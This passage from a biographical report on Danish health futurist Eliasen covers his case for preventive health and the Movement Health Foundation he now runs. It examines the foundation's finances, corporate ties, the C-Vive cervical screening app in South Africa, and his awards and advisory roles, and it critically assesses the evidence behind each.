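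Eliasen was one of five people on the editorial team of *The Next Era in Global Health*, a report the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies produced during the COVID-19 pandemic. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes drugs, paid for the report through its Business Innovation Garage, a department that looks for new technology. The report attributes about 11% of a person's health to medical care and 60% to behaviour and social circumstances, and concludes that money spent on the latter should achieve much more. This does not follow from the percentages, because behaviour may have a large effect on health and still be expensive or difficult to change. The report acknowledges that the returns are hard to quantify.

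### The case for intervening earlier

Eliasen told BPI that societies built their health systems 100 to 150 years ago to deal with infections, accidents and violence, and still train staff and design hospitals for emergencies. Most illness in rich countries is now chronic. As a result, he argued, diseases that doctors could have caught early and treated cheaply reach the hospital only once they have become acute. He said his team estimated that 30% of the disease burden in the "northern part of the world" was avoidable.

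For this reason he wanted governments to treat health spending as an investment. In his editorial he argued that money now spent on the last days and months of life would do more good if it were spent on the same person earlier. According to CIFS's 2018 slides, the most expensive 10% of patients in Denmark accounted for about 75% of health costs in 2013. Keeping even some of them from becoming seriously ill could save a great deal of money, provided that doctors can identify them in advance.

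Genomics, scans and biomarkers (measurable signs of disease in the body) were meant to help with that. But Eliasen's emphasis had changed since FarGen, and he now wanted to start with secondary prevention, among people in the early stages of a chronic disease, because results there would prove that the approach works. This partly avoids Helen Wallace's objection to FarGen that genomes could not predict common diseases in time, since finding a disease that has already begun is easier than predicting one.

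Eliasen also saw early detection as a way to join personal and public health, which governments usually organise separately. He argued that if personal data helped 80% of people to manage more of their own care, the health service would have more time for the 10 to 20% who will always need much more help. He considered this part of a social contract in which everyone pays in and those who fall ill receive help.

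His argument was also political. As a young man he had spent two years in Brazil soon after military rule ended, and he was horrified by what dictatorship had done to open discussion there. He came to see health as the most important pillar of society and a condition of healthy democracy, and traced support for extreme movements to decades in which societies had left people behind. He presented this as a conviction drawn from experience and cited no study.

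### Privacy, money and unequal benefits

A system that learns from daily life has to collect data about it, and the data map in CIFS's 2018 slides includes sexual activity, online payments and GPS tracking. Another slide suggests that methods from China's social credit system, which rewards and penalises behaviour, could be useful in preventive health, though it adds that individuals would need protection from abuse. The report for Novo Nordisk gave more weight to privacy. It cited Amnesty International's criticism of the contact-tracing apps in Bahrain, Kuwait and Norway, and proposed "dynamic consent" in place of blanket permission. At the Roche launch, where the panel discussed health care in 2050, Eliasen predicted that by then patients would see in real time how others used their data, although the Nordic plan needed such safeguards 20 years earlier.

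The podcast's host, who works with insurers, raised a more damaging objection. Private insurers in Germany had told him that most people who use their prevention programmes already look after themselves. If that is generally true, moving money from treatment to prevention could widen the inequalities that Eliasen wanted to reduce, because it would shift services from the sick to the healthy.

Eliasen agreed that this happens and said schools should teach children about health, since not everyone learns good habits at home. He said smoking, drinking and processed food were obvious places to start. However, teaching children would take decades to show results and does little for adults already at risk. Secondary prevention is a better answer because doctors can offer it to patients who would never sign up for a wellness course, though it only reaches people who see a doctor.

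Eliasen said that nobody wanted to pay for primary prevention because those who would benefit from it were not interested in investing. He thought municipalities ought to care, since they support people who cannot work because of avoidable illness. Pension funds had less reason to, because they pay out more when people live longer. He hoped that proof from secondary prevention would change some minds.

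He also proposed that governments record the average burden of disease over a person's life and aim to lower it by 5 or 10% in five years, rather than judge a health system mainly by access to hospitals. This would be a better test of whether prevention works than the amount spent on it. To answer the host's objection, though, governments would also need separate figures for rich and poor, because the average can fall while the people in most need remain just as ill.

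## The Movement Health Foundation and international roles

While Eliasen advocated prevention in the Nordic countries, he also helped lead Movement Health 2030 (Movimiento Salud 2030 in Spanish), a programme in Latin America. It looked for weak points in national health systems and tested digital solutions on a small scale. The programme grew into the foundation he now runs.

### From a Roche programme to a foundation

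Accounts of the programme's origin differ. *A partnership initiative launched in 2020*, from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS), presents it as a joint effort. *Movement Health 2030*, from Board of Innovation, a consultancy that worked on the programme, says Roche launched it in 2019 with CIFS, guided by Rifat Atun, a professor of global health systems at Harvard. Hector Pourtale ran it from inside Roche. The Movement Health Foundation dates the movement to 2019 and the project to 2020, which probably explains the discrepancy. It names three leaders: Atun, Eliasen and Rolf Hönger, who headed Roche's pharmaceutical business in Latin America. Roche therefore seems to have led the programme, with CIFS as its research partner. The other two corporate founders, Microsoft and the scanner maker Siemens Healthineers, first appear in the foundation's history in 2023.

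In each country, CIFS interviewed experts and held workshops on what was wrong with the health system and what it should look like in 2030. The organisers then invited innovators to propose solutions, and local partners tested some of them. The first completed project, in Cusco, Peru, in 2021, digitised health workers' shift schedules so that managers could compare staffing with patient numbers.

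The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Movement Health Foundation Launch* credits the programme with a "dramatic improvement" in child development and staff productivity in Peru, at no extra cost. It also reports that lung cancer patients in Chile reached effective treatment 30% sooner. These results are hard to judge because the institute was a partner in the work and gives no patient numbers or comparison groups.

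Board of Innovation expected the programme to reach 57 countries and run 80 pilots within three years. The foundation names projects in far fewer countries, including Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, Algeria, Bulgaria, Ghana and South Africa.

The partners set up the foundation in Geneva on 6 March 2023 and announced it that May, alongside WHO's annual assembly. Atun became chair, and Eliasen joined the board while still director of health at CIFS. The Robert Bosch Academy calls him a co-founder. This is loosely accurate, since he had helped lead the programme from early on, but the foundation lists Roche, Siemens Healthineers, Microsoft and CIFS as its founders.

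Pourtale was the foundation's executive director at the end of 2024, and Eliasen took over the post on 1 March 2025. Eliasen's Robert Bosch Academy profile, updated on 23 July 2026, still lists him as executive director. Nelson Mandela University in South Africa called him chief executive in March 2026, which seems to be another name for the same job. The foundation now lists him among its former board members, so he apparently runs it without a seat on the board.

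### What the foundation does

The foundation works in low- and middle-income countries, where its work on non-communicable diseases concentrates on cancer and cardiovascular disease. It funds digital tools, coordinates the organisations that build and use them, and tries to persuade governments to take over the tools. In Ghana, for example, it works with the health ministry and the Pharmacy Council to train pharmacists to screen for high blood pressure. The pharmacists record the results on a digital platform, which refers high-risk patients to a hospital.

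This is the secondary prevention that Eliasen had recommended starting with when he was at CIFS. One of the foundation's principles is to "make prevention profitable", which addresses his complaint that nobody wanted to pay for it. In the Movement Health Foundation's *Building Digital Bridges*, he argues that the technology already exists but decision-makers lack the will to use it. The article also says prevention could remove 30% of the global disease burden. His 2024 estimate covered only the global north, and the article offers no evidence for extending it to the rest of the world.

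In a summary of its work in 2024, the foundation says it expanded access to essential health care for 13.5 million people, about two-thirds of them through health data platforms in Mexico City. It spent roughly $2 million that year, or about 15 cents per person. The total probably includes everyone a system could serve, even people who never used it.

Two other claims in the summary are harder to accept. The foundation says that screening in 400 Ghanaian pharmacy networks reduced mortality by 30%. It began work in Africa only in 2023, which left little time to measure deaths, and the summary doesn't identify the population or the comparison used. The foundation also says that faster cancer diagnosis in South Africa cut treatment costs by 20% in 2024. Its main cancer project there was still being designed at the end of that year, so the figure either comes from different work or is a forecast.

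### Governance, money and corporate ties

The Movement Health Foundation had fewer than ten employees and did not pay its board members, according to its *Financial Report 2024* (2025). The Swiss federal authority for foundations supervises it. An outside firm found no problems in the accounts, but conducted only a limited examination, which is less thorough than a full audit.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
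| Donations | $2.83 million | $1.82 million |
| Spending on projects | $0.38 million | $1.62 million |
| Spending on fundraising and administration | $0.43 million | $0.39 million |
| Result after investment income and financial costs | $2.10 million surplus | $0.16 million loss |

Donations fell by 36% in 2024, but the foundation could draw on its first-year surplus, much of which it had invested. The foundation spent $1.3 million on consultants that year, more than twice what it spent on staff. Eliasen took over an organisation with falling income and about $2 million in reserve.

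The Movement Health Foundation does not name its donors in its accounts. Its *Partnership for Innovation* describes its partners as "investors and experts" who contribute knowledge and resources. The partners include the four founders, the consultancies BCG and EY, and Harvard Innovation Labs, a centre for student entrepreneurs. How much each partner gives is not public.

At the end of 2024, the six board members included Hönger, Tisha Boatman of Siemens Healthineers, Eliasen from CIFS, and Pourtale, who had run the programme at Roche. At least four of the six therefore had ties to the founders. The membership has since changed a good deal. The Movement Health Foundation's *Global Board Members* lists ten people under Ana Rita Gonzalez, who heads the firm Policy Wisdom. They include Obiageli Ezekwesili, a former World Bank vice president for Africa, and Emilio Santelices, a former health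 minister of Chile. None of the ten works for Roche, Siemens Healthineers or Microsoft, though a Microsoft executive sits on the separate Latin American board.

Sanofi's head of public affairs for respiratory disease now sits on the global board. The company had earlier helped pay for the lung disease indices that Eliasen's team produced at CIFS. CIFS still has an adviser on the global board, and Aron Szpisjak, Eliasen's successor at CIFS, sits on both regional boards.

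The companies have a commercial interest in this work. If more people have scans and tests, Siemens Healthineers and Roche can sell more equipment, diagnostics and cancer drugs. Microsoft sells the kind of computing services that digital health systems need. The foundation is fairly open about the attraction. Its *Scaling Digital Innovation to Strengthen Health Systems* offers prospective partners "connections and deep insights" into low- and middle-income countries.

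The foundation and its partners defend the arrangement on practical grounds. Atun said at the launch that no single organisation or company could solve the world's greatest health problems. Of the four founders, Siemens Healthineers was to supply diagnostics, Microsoft technology, Roche medical knowledge, and CIFS research into what each country needed.

Early detection of cervical cancer saves lives whoever profits from it, so the projects can still be worthwhile despite the companies' commercial interest. But that interest gives the companies a reason to favour problems that scans, drugs and software can solve over others, such as a shortage of nurses. Publishing the size of each donation would help outsiders judge how much influence the companies have.

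### C-Vive, a cervical cancer project in South Africa

The best-documented project from Eliasen's time as director is C-Vive, a web app that guides women through cervical cancer screening. Cervical cancer is highly preventable because screening can find abnormal cells before they turn into cancer. South Africa recorded 33.2 new cases per 100,000 women in 2022, compared with an average of 14.2 in upper-middle-income countries, according to International Business Times' *New Screening Campaign Uses Technology to Transform Cancer Care for Underserved Women*. About 70 to 75% of South African patients learn they have the disease only when it is advanced.

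The project began before Eliasen became director. The Clinton Foundation's *Empowering Women to Live Cancer Free* records that in 2024 Movement Health committed to a two-year programme in South Africa and Peru, worth about $1.25 million. It hoped to affect 50,000 people "directly or indirectly" in the first stage. The Clinton Foundation publicises such commitments but does not pay for them.

Darelle van Greunen and her team at Nelson Mandela University built the app, with money and strategic advice from Movement Health. The idea came from conversations with women who avoided screening because they did not know what it involved or had heard frightening myths (Nelson Mandela University, 2025). The app therefore uses icons and plain language, with audio in isiXhosa and Afrikaans for women who have difficulty reading. It runs in a browser, so nobody has to download it. Health workers also use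 it to explain the disease to patients. The plan included a guide to nearby clinics, but its maps were still missing when International Business Times described the app in 2025.

By March 2026, more than 100,000 women had received counselling on cervical and breast cancer through outreach linked to the app, and nearly 5,000 had been screened. These numbers come from a press event that Siemens Healthineers hosted in Johannesburg, as reported in Press Portal's *New Digital Health Platform Helps Close Gap In Cervical Cancer Screening* (2026). The project easily passed its target if counselling counts as an effect. Fewer than one woman was screened for every twenty counselled, although some of the others may not have been due for a test.

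The figures also don't show how many of the 5,000 would have gone for screening anyway, how many had abnormal results and how many of those received treatment. The partners planned to compare screening rates and cancer cases with provincial data between April and June 2026. Screening rates would be a fair early test, but cancer cases would be a poor one because the disease takes years to develop and better screening at first finds cases that doctors would otherwise have caught later.

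The partners now want to stop women from dropping out between a positive test and treatment. They propose a digital health wallet, a record linked to a unique patient number that clinics, laboratories and hospitals can use to follow a referral. Movement Health and the university held a symposium on it on 11 March 2026, with Ezekwesili as the main speaker. In Nelson Mandela University's announcement (2026), Eliasen said that a woman who enters the health system "should not disappear between appointments".

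The wallet raises a different privacy problem from the one Eliasen faced in the Faroes. The Genetic Biobank could protect people by hiding their names from its staff, but a wallet has to identify the same patient at every clinic. It would also hold information that many women want to keep private, since 30 to 40% of South Africa's cervical cancer cases occur in women with HIV.

In Peru, the foundation signed an agreement with the regional government of Lambayeque on 4 February 2025. The project there adapts the Cusco scheduling system so that clinics can coordinate cancer appointments and track test results. The foundation expects it to benefit 170,000 women but has not reported how many it has reached.

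### Awards and fellowships

Eliasen received his main award, the International Achievement Award, in Orlando on 13 February 2019. It came from HIMSS, an international association for health information technology that then had some 72,000 individual members. The award goes to one member of HIMSS's Future50 scheme, a group of leading figures in the field, for "extraordinary contributions" to the association's own communities over the past year. Eliasen was then on its Nordic planning committee, and HIMSS (2019) praised him as a "bridge builder". The award therefore recognised networking and service within the association more than any measured result in health care. Eliasen expected it to "open doors" outside Europe.

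From August 2023 to April 2024 he was a Richard von Weizsäcker Fellow at the Robert Bosch Academy, which invites experts and decision-makers to spend time in Berlin. Some later biographies list the fellowship as current.

He also belongs to Sciana, a network for health leaders supported by three health organisations from Britain, Switzerland and Germany. The network called him an honorary fellow in March 2025, and its undated profile lists him as co-chair and a member of the fourth cohort. The other members on that page all come from the three sponsors' countries, which may be why Eliasen's fellowship is honorary.

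### Advisory posts

At WHO, Eliasen has a leading role in the Strategic Partners' Initiative for Data and Digital Health. WHO's European office and the European Commission launched this network in Copenhagen on 13 June 2024 to help the region's 53 member states use health technology safely and affordably. Computer Weekly reports that the network has more than 100 representatives from governments, universities, charities and companies. Four working groups do most of its work.

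Biographies give him different titles. The Robert Bosch Academy and Concordia, which organises international policy meetings, call him co-chair, while his own foundation calls him vice-chair. WHO/Europe's *Strategic Partners' Initiative for Data and Digital Health* (2025), the page for the network's first progress report, lists no chairs. "Co-chair" has slightly better support because it appears in the July 2026 profile, but only WHO could confirm which title is correct.

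His bioethics post is also unclear. HIMSS described him in 2019 as chair of the "Danish UNESCO bioethical committee", and an older Movement Health biography used almost the same title. The foundation's current biography lists him as "Chair for Denmark at the International Chair in Bioethics". This title replaced the older one on the foundation's site, and none of these biographies lists both. The two titles probably refer to the same position, though none of the documents on his career includes confirmation from UNESCO or the International Chair.

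Two more seats are known only from biographies, which give no starting dates. One is on the World Economic Forum's advisory group on digital health care. The other is in an expert community on "data free flow with trust" at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The phrase refers to the idea that data should be able to cross borders without losing legal protection. The OECD seat matters for Eliasen's plans because patients' records often fall under different laws in different countries.

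The Robert Bosch Academy is also the only source for his newest role, as co-chair of the artificial intelligence working group of the Nature Medicine Commission on Quality Health Information for All. The journal *Nature Medicine* helped set up the commission, which wants people everywhere to have health information they can understand and trust. The O’Neill Institute (2025), a health law centre at Georgetown University in Washington, hosts it. According to the World Health Summit, the commission itself has four co-chairs and 20 members, and plans to publish its recommendations in mid-2027.
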